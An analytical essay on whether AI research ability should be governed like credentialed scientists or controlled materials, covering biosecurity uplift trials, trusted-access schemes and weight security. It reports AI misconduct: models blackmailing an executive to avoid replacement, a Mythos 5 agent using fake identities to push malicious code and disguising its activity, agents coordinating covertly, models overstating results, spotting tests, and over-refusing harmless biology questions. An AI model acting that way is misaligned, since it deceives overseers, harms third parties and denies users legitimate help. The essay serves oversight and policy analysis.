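*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage carried over to physical work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to pick.

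The five tasks used a harmless virus to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the expected number of finishers in the AI group would have been nine or ten, and the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting that effect. The partial results lean towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and participants with AI generally got further through each procedure. After the trial, the team chose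 a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills by watching. But more than half of the group without AI also learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to depend heavily on personal instruction.

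Much of the AI group's difficulty came from bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that the models were frequently wrong, for example about which DNA fragments to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice held the novices back as much as poor manual skill did, a trial with current models could find a larger effect. In another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, which makes inexperience a poor defence.

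The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either a new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Graders marked the plans against 14 criteria. The trial does not settle the matter, because it was too small for a statistically significant result and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

A large uplift in the laboratory would not raise the danger by the same factor. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a finding of five-fold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. The forecasters had also overestimated uplift in the original trial, where they expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks.

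### Research labour and research judgement

The scarcity of skilled people also limits how much work they can do. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The agents worked about 20,000 hours in total, roughly what one person works in ten years of a full-time job. As of early October nobody knew what the system did.

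Some of the credit is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that the discovery was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying but suspected people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it did not train Claude on users' conversations and its biology team could not see them. The episode is good evidence that a company can buy an enormous amount of research labour for a day, but weaker evidence that the agents could choose a worthwhile question themselves.

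Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has found that judgement is still a weakness of AI models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed, which the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both overstated their results. In November, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard it expects of an employee on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

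These findings are reassuring about open-ended research, where somebody has to decide which question matters and whether an answer is good, but less so about problems whose answers a computer can check. A model attacking a cipher can try thousands of bad ideas because a working attack is easy to recognise. Recreating a known pathogen also takes correct instructions and some persistence rather than original ideas, and models have already improved at providing the instructions.

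### Ability and motive

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI could give the ability to cause mass harm to people with a different character from those who usually have it. Someone capable of releasing a plague today has probably spent years in education and has a disciplined personality, a good career and a lot to lose. A disturbed person who wants to kill at random usually lacks that training. If a model could guide such a person through the whole process, society would no longer be protected by the fact that few people have both the motive and the ability.

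In the earlier example, 100,000 skilled people produced an expected 0.05 attacks per decade. Suppose that AI gave the same skill to ten million people who were twice as likely to attempt an attack, while the chances of getting the materials (one in ten) and escaping notice (one in two) stayed the same:

10,000,000 × 2/100,000 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 10 attacks per decade

That is a 200-fold increase, of which a factor of 100 comes from the larger number of capable people and a factor of two from their assumed greater inclination to mass violence. Nobody has measured how much more inclined unskilled people are to mass violence, so the larger number of capable people is the better-supported reason for worry. The calculation also assumes that AI supplies all the missing skill, which the laboratory trial suggests mid-2025 models did not.

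Amodei acknowledges that an attack requiring months of careful work may not appeal to an impulsive person, even if a model explains every step. Biological weapons are also hard to aim and might infect the attacker. These obstacles probably deter many of the people who commit shootings, but they would not deter a patient group such as Aum Shinrikyo. Chan and colleagues expect organised groups to get more practical use from AI than lone attackers because groups can pool skills and equipment. They also think that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. The main concern may therefore be people who already have some of the ability needed to carry out an attack.

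A link between ability and good character can protect people even if it has exceptions. Another objection is that Khan and, if the FBI was right, Bruce Ivins showed the link was never very strong, but their cases stand out because they are rare.

The best objection is that using a model differs from acquiring an education. A graduate keeps her knowledge when she leaves university, but a person who relies on a hosted model for expertise loses most of it when the developer refuses a request or closes the account. The developer could in effect restore the link between ability and character by withholding dangerous help from people it does not trust. This works only if the model's safeguards work, and it is impossible if anyone can download the model's weights.

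A model working as an agent may also have dangerous tendencies of its own. In a 2025 study called *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers at Anthropic placed models from several companies in a fictional firm, and some of the models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. The scenario was contrived and the models are now old, so the study is weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in practice. But if a model does have a dangerous tendency, every copy has it, whereas one dangerous microbiologist in 100,000 does not make the others dangerous.

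### Deterrence and control

A model cannot be imprisoned or lose a career, but the law can still punish the person who misuses it, and perhaps the company that supplied it. Deterrence may still have weakened, because a user no longer needs the teachers, supervisors and colleagues who might once have noticed something wrong. Work can also happen too fast for anyone to intervene. Khan's colleague had years to raise the alarm, while the DNA search took less than a day.

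A hosted model is far easier to monitor than a scientist. One trial stored novices' conversations with the models, so Rodriguez and colleagues could work out why the novices had failed in the laboratory. No comparable record exists of a scientist's thinking. A developer can also refuse a request before any harm occurs, whereas a university cannot withhold knowledge it has already taught a student.

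How well refusal works depends on the safeguards. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work, despite the models' safeguards. Those were 2025 models, and developers have had time to improve since, but the figure shows that a company able to refuse a request may still fail to do so.

Monitoring, like vetting, can flag far more innocent people than dangerous ones when dangerous people are rare. If one in a million of a service's 100 million users wanted to make a weapon, a filter that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest would flag 90 dangerous people and about 100,000 innocent ones. But a mistake in monitoring can do much less harm. A student who is wrongly refused can look for a textbook, whereas a microbiologist who wrongly fails a background check may lose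 a job. Developers can therefore tolerate a rate of false alarms that would be unacceptable in a personnel reliability programme.

The US government has also shown that it can stop some AI research quickly. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, according to anonymous sources cited in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report of 7 December 2026 in The Jerusalem Post. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do such sensitive work, and whether to demand to see any significant findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

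Officials could never have halted this much human mathematics by asking three employers to stop. But the pause has limits. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that telling AI companies to stop researching cryptography is unwise and will not work. Anthropic and OpenAI also pointed out that research continues outside American laboratories, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A pause gains time only while the companies that obey it are well ahead of everyone else, and it delays the discovery of flaws that defenders could have fixed.

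When someone runs a downloaded model, the police can still watch for outward signs such as purchases of materials, but that person may have learned what they need in private. Deterrence is therefore stronger for some models than it was for scientists and much weaker for others, depending more on who holds the weights than on how capable the model is.

### General ability and hazardous ability

If general research ability reliably predicted hazardous ability in AI models, officials could identify the dangerous ones by testing how good they were at science, and such a test would sort models better than it sorts people.

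There is some reason to expect a connection. The model that beat the virologists in 2025 was general-purpose. Beneficial and harmful aims can also be very close together. Chan and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules. When researchers reversed that objective, the model listed tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules within hours. OpenAI warned in its safety report on GPT-6.2 that open-ended scientific creativity "could be a gateway to threat-relevant avenues of research" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). It therefore tests whether its models can invent new methods in computational biology, even when the task is harmless.

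General ability might also let a model build a replacement for a hazardous tool that its developer has withheld. Some developers of specialised biology models publish only some details of how the models work, partly to prevent misuse. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces a test of whether general coding agents can recreate such models from limited public information. The institute expects agents to get better at this as their research and coding improve, which could make withholding the tools less effective.

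However, general research ability and specialized abilities that could be dangerous do not always occur together. Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences, has no general research ability, but scientists used it and its successor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the genomes worked. A test of general scientific skill would not detect a similar model trained for a more dangerous purpose. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, very capable general models could explain how to grow cells but made serious mistakes when assembling DNA. Developers also try to separate the two kinds of ability, for instance by removing hazardous training data.

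General test scores do not predict even ordinary research performance very well. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly equal on Epoch AI's overall index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable when Epoch graded both on Epoch's own work. An official who used such an index to decide which models to restrict might treat two models alike even though their abilities differed considerably.

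Testing models has practical advantages over testing people. An examiner can put thousands of questions to a model, repeat them under different conditions and apply the results to every identical copy. It is also easier to test a model directly for a hazard, such as the ability to help with a dangerous virus, than to test a scientist, who could decline to answer. But models may also hide what they can do. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

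### Which premises survive

The premise about scarcity fails for research that a model can do entirely on a computer, and this is the largest difference from the human case. The premise still partly holds for laboratory work, where the best trial found that 2025 models helped modestly at most, but that trial is a poor guide to what later models can do.

The premises about materials, motive and deterrence are weaker for AI. Research ability can now expose flaws in cryptography without any controlled material, although biological weapons still require organisms and equipment. AI may give people dangerous skills without the years of training that used to come with them, and a hosted model's refusals only partly make up for that. Deterrence weakens where anyone can run a private copy of a model, although it strengthens where a developer can watch and stop the model.

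Governments have a reason to regulate AI models that did not apply to skilled people, but a high score for general research ability is still a poor way to decide which models to restrict. Although testing a model is cheaper than examining thousands of scientists, such a test would restrict models that mostly do useful work and miss specialised ones that might be more dangerous.

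## Governing AI research ability like a credentialed researcher

Governing AI research ability like a credentialed researcher can mean checking the people who use a model or checking the model itself. In the first case, a developer or government gives the model's more dangerous help only to users who pass the check. In the second, somebody lets the model do certain research only if it meets conditions like those for a scientist's licence. AI companies already check users in biology and computer security. No government issues a researcher's licence to a model, but companies and outside evaluators have begun to ask some of the questions about models that a licensing board might ask about a scientist.

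### Credentials for users

Checking users makes sense if four things are true.

- Some of a model's help is valuable to honest researchers and dangerous in other hands.
- A check can separate the two groups well enough to reduce misuse.
- People who fail the check cannot easily get equally good help elsewhere.
- The check costs honest researchers less than the harm it prevents.

#### OpenAI's trusted access for biology

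Under trusted access, an AI developer gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public. OpenAI has one such scheme for biologists who use its general-purpose models and another for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. It launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for selected customers, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. In Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, an OpenAI manager said that limiting access was meant to get as much use as possible from the model while reducing the potential for misuse.

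Organisations, rather than individuals, apply for GPT-Rosalind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a company applies under a business contract, while a laboratory at a US university can use a separate academic plan, for which its lead scientist applies. Approval covers only that laboratory. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a related biodefence programme that accepts qualified applicants from any country and whose early partners include a company that screens DNA orders.

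The person who submits the form must pass a government ID check. According to OpenAI's *Request access* page, the company looks for organisations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit and have good governance and tight security. Good governance includes a way to report misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person accountable for safety. Tight security means giving access only to people with an approved need and removing it promptly when that need ends.

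The scheme for general-purpose models has similar checks. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a purpose that fits their institution's mission, and customers may use the access only for work described in their application. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse, and must cover outsiders' claims against OpenAI if someone uses their credentials in breach of the terms. OpenAI can end access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for safety.

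GPT-Rosalind has two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for more advanced biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation with Discovery approval needs another review to move to Research, and OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly. Neither tier lets customers offer the model to the public through their own products.

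Approved users still face some restrictions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme that gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but blocks output associated with making weapons or with other acute risks.

#### A check that human skill never carried

None of OpenAI's published criteria measures how good a scientist the applicant is. The criteria resemble the select agent rules, under which an institution registers for a stated purpose before anyone there gets access. But OpenAI leaves more of the vetting to the institution. The FBI checks every person with access to a select agent, whereas OpenAI asks customers to run background checks "where appropriate".

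The select agent rules restrict access to pathogens, though, while OpenAI's schemes restrict access to expert help. Hannah Boyd learned virology without anyone's permission, and a colleague can informally explain a difficult technique to her. To get the same explanation from GPT-Rosalind, she needs an employer that OpenAI has approved, and she would lose access to the model if she left her job. A retired virologist with the same skill may have no institution to apply through.

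The burden could be small if ordinary models answer most biological questions, or considerable if research comes to depend on restricted models. Affiliation determines who bears it, much as nationality determines which students the know-how controls affect.

#### Schemes for computer security

In computer security, OpenAI offers its most capable models to vetted businesses and security professionals through its *Request Daybreak Access* page. OpenAI says there that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its other safeguards.

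Anthropic itself chooses who can use its Mythos 5 model. It offers the model by invitation only, through a programme for defensive security work called Project Glasswing, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5 lacks the safety classifiers (automatic filters) that Anthropic builds into Fable 5, the version it sells generally. Defenders have good reason to want a model without these filters, since they must often try an attack to find out whether it works. But the scheme depends more on choosing the right users than OpenAI's biology schemes do, because fewer filters remain to stop anyone Anthropic was wrong to trust.

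#### Which questions should need a credential

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tests which biological questions AI models refuse to answer and recommends who should get the answers. Fifteen specialists wrote the 542 questions, which *BioTIER* sorts into three sets.

| Set | Typical content | Answer for the public | Answer for verified scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | How to obtain live high-risk pathogens or evade DNA screening | No | No, except to researchers testing the safeguards |
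| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | Detailed methods for engineering viruses | No | Yes, with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | Ordinary biology and general facts about risky subjects | Yes | Yes |

A credential would matter only for the middle set. This makes the proposal attractive, because nobody would need approval to learn ordinary biology and almost no credential would give access to the most dangerous instructions. Marshall and colleagues would also let developers keep material on select agents restricted even for verified scientists.

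The test results suggest that some models currently refuse questions they should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 per cent of the questions in the two riskier sets, the highest rate among 52 models, but it also refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless questions. The wrongly refused questions were mostly about subjects close to the dangerous ones, and virologists and biosafety officers work on those subjects. A credential could spare them these refusals, but better filters would help everybody, including people without an institutional affiliation.

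Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has systematically deployed this kind of verification for AI in biology. Scientists might share their credentials, impostors might fake them, and institutions vary in how well they supervise staff. Verification can also confirm someone's identity without revealing their intentions. Larry Wayne Harris got his plague bacteria with a false letterhead, and a false university account would work just as well today. OpenAI's identity checks make that harder, but an impostor could still steal the account of a scientist who has already passed them.

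#### Whether attackers could go elsewhere

A strict developer achieves little if an attacker can ask a more permissive model. DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights anyone can download, gave a substantive answer to 379 of the 398 questions in the two riskier sets. Someone who tried six models could get answers to 388 of them. Even a user limited to four leading models that developers host themselves could get answers to about 60 per cent of the questions by trying each model in turn.

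These figures exaggerate how much help an attacker would get. The test measured whether a model answered, not whether the answer was right, and bad advice held back many novices in the laboratory trial. Downloadable models are also less capable than the best hosted ones, so the leading developers can still deny an attacker the best help by refusing. Those refusals will matter less as downloadable models improve. Trusted access therefore protects people best when it covers abilities that only a few hosted models have. Once equally good help is free to download, trusted access burdens scientists without making anyone safer.

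#### Dangerous insiders and wrongful refusals

An approved institution may employ someone like Bruce Ivins, if the FBI was right about him. Suppose that trusted access eventually covered 500,000 scientists and that one in 10,000 would misuse it, the rate assumed earlier for people with access to select agents:

500,000 × 1/10,000 = 50 dangerous users

At the same rate, about one of the 8,902 people approved for select agents would be dangerous. A scheme open to most biologists would therefore admit many more dangerous people than the pathogen rules do, even if its vetting were equally good.

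However, those 50 people would get advice, while staff at a select agent laboratory get the pathogen itself. They would also leave a record of their questions, and the developer could keep blocking the worst requests. These protections are useful but can fail. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had not noticed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

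Another complaint is that a private company now decides who counts as a legitimate scientist. Congress wrote the list of people who may not handle select agents, and anyone the FBI check excludes can appeal. OpenAI, by contrast, tells rejected applicants to follow the instructions in their decision notice. In OpenAI's defence, these applicants can still use ordinary models, textbooks and other companies' products, and a developer that suspects an attack needs to act faster than a court can. These are fair points while research ability is available from many sources. If most laboratories came to depend on two or three companies, a refusal could damage a career, and the case for published reasons and an independent appeal would be much stronger.

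### Credentials for models

The Maryland group's 2007 proposal set three conditions for a scientist's personal licence: technical qualification, training in how others might misuse research, and a clean background. Applying these conditions to a model requires evidence of what it can do, how it will behave and what it has already done. Licensing a model this way also assumes that the evidence predicts its behaviour in real work, and that someone can effectively withdraw the licence if it does not.

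#### Competence

Competence should be the easiest condition to examine, since a model can be given any number of tests. A minimum standard could prevent harm if a model will run a laboratory, where a mistake might release something dangerous. But like medical licensing, the standard would not restrict the most capable candidates.

Tests of AI research ability are also becoming too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company's best tests of whether its models can automate AI research are now saturated, which means they no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen extensive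 private data, so even well-informed evaluators can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

#### Training in the rules and the July 2026 incident

Scientists train in the rules by taking a course and perhaps a test. A model can recite biosafety rules perfectly, so the important question is whether it follows them. Some of the best evidence on this comes from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026.

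The institute was testing whether AI agents could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To find the limits of what the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

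In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

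Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it from doing so. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended limits. That mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes did the same thing when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. UK AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

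The agent might also have thought that its victims were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test to investigate this. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers.

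A model can therefore give the right answer about a rule and then break it. Human scientists do this too, but an examiner can at least expect a scientist's fear of dismissal to discourage it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this incident and some others partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. A licensing exam for models would have to give them difficult work and an opportunity to cheat, because questions about the rules would not reveal these faults.

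#### A clean record

A background check on a model would look for past misconduct, and developers keep far better records of their models than police keep of scientists. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

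Those records were still incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked some tests with internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That model would have had a clean record for seven months because nobody had checked the tests in which the incident occurred.

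Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The only serious incidents it found were the same four. No employer could examine a scientist's past so thoroughly. But a Claude model was judging other Claude models, and it might share their blind spots.

A clean record also has to belong to the model applying for the licence. Developers replace their models every few months, so a new one has almost no history. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment (a tendency to act against the intentions of the people in charge) is unlikely in the current ones. The argument has some force, because successive models come from similar training, but an earlier model's record is only indirect evidence about its successor.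 The same report notes that a model's tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

A model may behave well in a test because training has improved it or because it knows it is being tested. When the institute replayed its July scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The institute and Anthropic disagreed about which explanation accounted for the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Good conduct deserves more suspicion when the model knows it is being tested, but Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

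#### METR's review of the evidence

METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) comes closest to an outside board's judgement of whether models are trustworthy. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, up from "very low" in its previous report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards.

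METR was reassured mainly by what the models could not do, which is an awkward basis for a licence, since a board approves a surgeon for being skilled and dependable. That reassurance would stop applying as the models improved. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

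No licensing board should accept the terms METR worked under. Jurkovic and colleagues relied on Anthropic's own internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, so the review was not an independent examination of the models. But Anthropic made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions, so the review is credible as a criticism of the company's evidence.

#### Treating a model as a possible insider threat

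If examiners cannot establish that a model is trustworthy, an organisation can assume that it may not be. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). An authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

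Nadella's proposal is more like a personnel reliability programme than a licence, because the checks continue after the model starts work. It also assumes less, since a company does not have to predict a model's behaviour if it can limit what the model can access, notice misconduct quickly and intervene. The company can also do things with a model that would be intolerable or impossible with an employee, such as recording every step of its work and shutting it down without notice.

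The July incident shows both the value of such a programme and how it can fail. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the institute did not notice it until 28 July, when general security software detected suspicious traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. The institute has since begun to tighten limits on internet access and to build monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. METR suspected, based on examples missing from the public version of the risk report, that Anthropic's monitoring was also weaker than the public evidence suggested.

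Reliability programmes for people depend heavily on colleagues who report worrying behaviour, but an AI agent's closest colleagues may be copies of itself. In July, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Developers can assign a different model to watch for misconduct, but they cannot assume that agents working together will restrain one another as people sometimes do.

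Constant supervision of an AI agent is easier to justify in dangerous research, where laboratories already accept delays they would not accept elsewhere, even though it could defeat the agent's purpose of working unsupervised. Boyd cannot work with a Tier 1 select agent without continuing assessment, and a model that helps her with it could reasonably face the same. For harmless work, limiting what an AI agent can access would protect people with less interference.

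### What a licence would attach to

A scientist's licence covers one person, who can do one person's work. A model's licence would cover every copy, so a fault too rare to appear in an examination could still appear often in use. Suppose that a model completes 1,000 realistic tests without misconduct. By a standard statistical rule, the examiner can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If copies of the model then carry out 100,000 similar tasks a day, that upper bound allows:

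100,000 × 3/1,000 = 300 incidents a day

The true rate might be zero, but the examination could not show that. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in a million, the examiner would need about three million clean tests, all resembling real work. A model could take that many tests, unlike a scientist, at least where the work happens entirely on a computer. The licence could limit how many copies of the model may run until enough evidence has accumulated.

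If a developer hosted its own model, withdrawing the model's licence would take effect quickly, because the developer could stop every copy at once. This would also interrupt everyone who relied on the model for harmless work, so officials might hesitate to do it. If people had downloaded the weights, withdrawing the licence would stop only those who chose to comply.

The examiner would also have to specify which version of a model had passed, because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Marshall and colleagues put the same questions to four leading models in May 2026 and again on 2 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5 per cent of the risky questions in May and 73.5 per cent in July, while GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent. A licence issued in May would have described a stricter GPT-5.5 than the one in use by July.

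Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, all without the cyber safeguards that accompany its generally released models. A licence would therefore need to cover a particular combination of weights, filters, tools and permissions, and require a new test after any important change. British animal licences are similarly specific about procedures and species, but they don't have to account for software updates that change how the researcher behaves.

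#### Who would answer for a licensed model

A licence gives a scientist something to lose, but no court can hold a model liable. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) suggest part of a substitute in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They argue that AI agents doing science may need reputations that others can verify cryptographically, and that institutions will need ways to track accountability and liability.

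A verifiable reputation could help a laboratory decide whose agents to admit. It would deter misconduct only if someone suffered when the reputation fell and the agent could not easily start again under a new name. The agent in the July incident used several false identities and considered using another. A reputation system would therefore have to tie each agent to a person or company that could pay damages or lose permission to operate.

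Germany's pathogen law lets people without a permit work under a permit holder's supervision. A scientist could likewise answer for an AI agent, and lose the permit for supervising it badly. This would work if Boyd used one agent to plan her experiments, but not for a project like Anthropic's DNA search, because no scientist could follow what hundreds of agents were doing at once. At that scale the company would have to hold the permit, and officials would have to examine its monitoring and security as well as the model.

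## Governing AI research ability like a controlled material

Withdrawing a model's licence does not remove copies that other people hold. Some people who worry about AI would therefore start by guarding the weights, much as governments guard plutonium. Developers would have to secure the weights of their most capable models, track every copy and get permission before transferring one. Officials would control who possesses the weights, and would not need to judge how the model behaves.

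### The comparison with fissile material

The best-known version of this idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology because they think it will be essential to national power and could cause mass destruction. They argue that even rival states share an interest in keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists. They propose three kinds of control, each with a precedent.

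- Chips. States would monitor shipments of advanced AI chips, keep inventories and use location features in the chips to stop smuggling, as they do with the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons.
- Weights. Developers would protect the weights of advanced models from theft, as governments protect other sensitive information.
- Use. AI companies would detect and refuse malicious requests, as DNA suppliers screen orders.

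In this scheme, chips take the place of uranium, and weights are closer to a secret bomb design.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. It defined five levels of security by the attacker each should stop, from amateurs at the lowest level to the most capable states at the highest, even when the theft is a top priority for those states. The team thought the highest level would take years of investment and help from governments. The report's more immediate advice was to keep copies of the weights on a few monitored machines, give fewer employees access, and set up a programme against insider threats. A developer that did all this would run something like a select agent laboratory and would have the same difficulty spotting the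 rare dangerous employee.

### How weights compare with plutonium

Plutonium has all four of the properties that make a material easy to control, and chips have most of them, but weights do badly.

| Property | Plutonium | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes, it takes a reactor and a separation plant | Yes, few companies can make them | For a while, until other developers catch up |
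| Countable | Yes, within measurement error | Yes | Only the copies the developer knows about |
| Detectable | Yes, by its radiation | Large data centres are; single chips are not | Hardly, since an encrypted file looks like any other |
| Moves without copying | Yes | Yes | No |

Model weights resemble controlled materials most in their scarcity, since only a few companies can train the most capable models. But models with downloadable weights have been reaching similar abilities months later, whereas a country that wants plutonium still has to build much the same plants as in 1945. Guarding one company's weights therefore does more to delay the spread of an ability than to prevent it.

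Nuclear accounting would miss a theft of weights, since the original stays in place, but the size of the file offers some protection. Suppose that a model has a trillion weights and stores each in one byte, or eight bits. The time a thief needs to send them out depends on the connection:

at 1 gigabit per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

at 10 megabits per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days

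A developer that caps outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights gives its security staff days to notice a theft. Customers' text answers are tiny compared with the weights, so the cap need not affect them much. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025. They do not stop an employee from carrying out a drive, and they are useless after the first successful theft. Unlike stolen plutonium, which can make only a limited number of bombs, stolen weights can be copied as many times as the thief has storage for.

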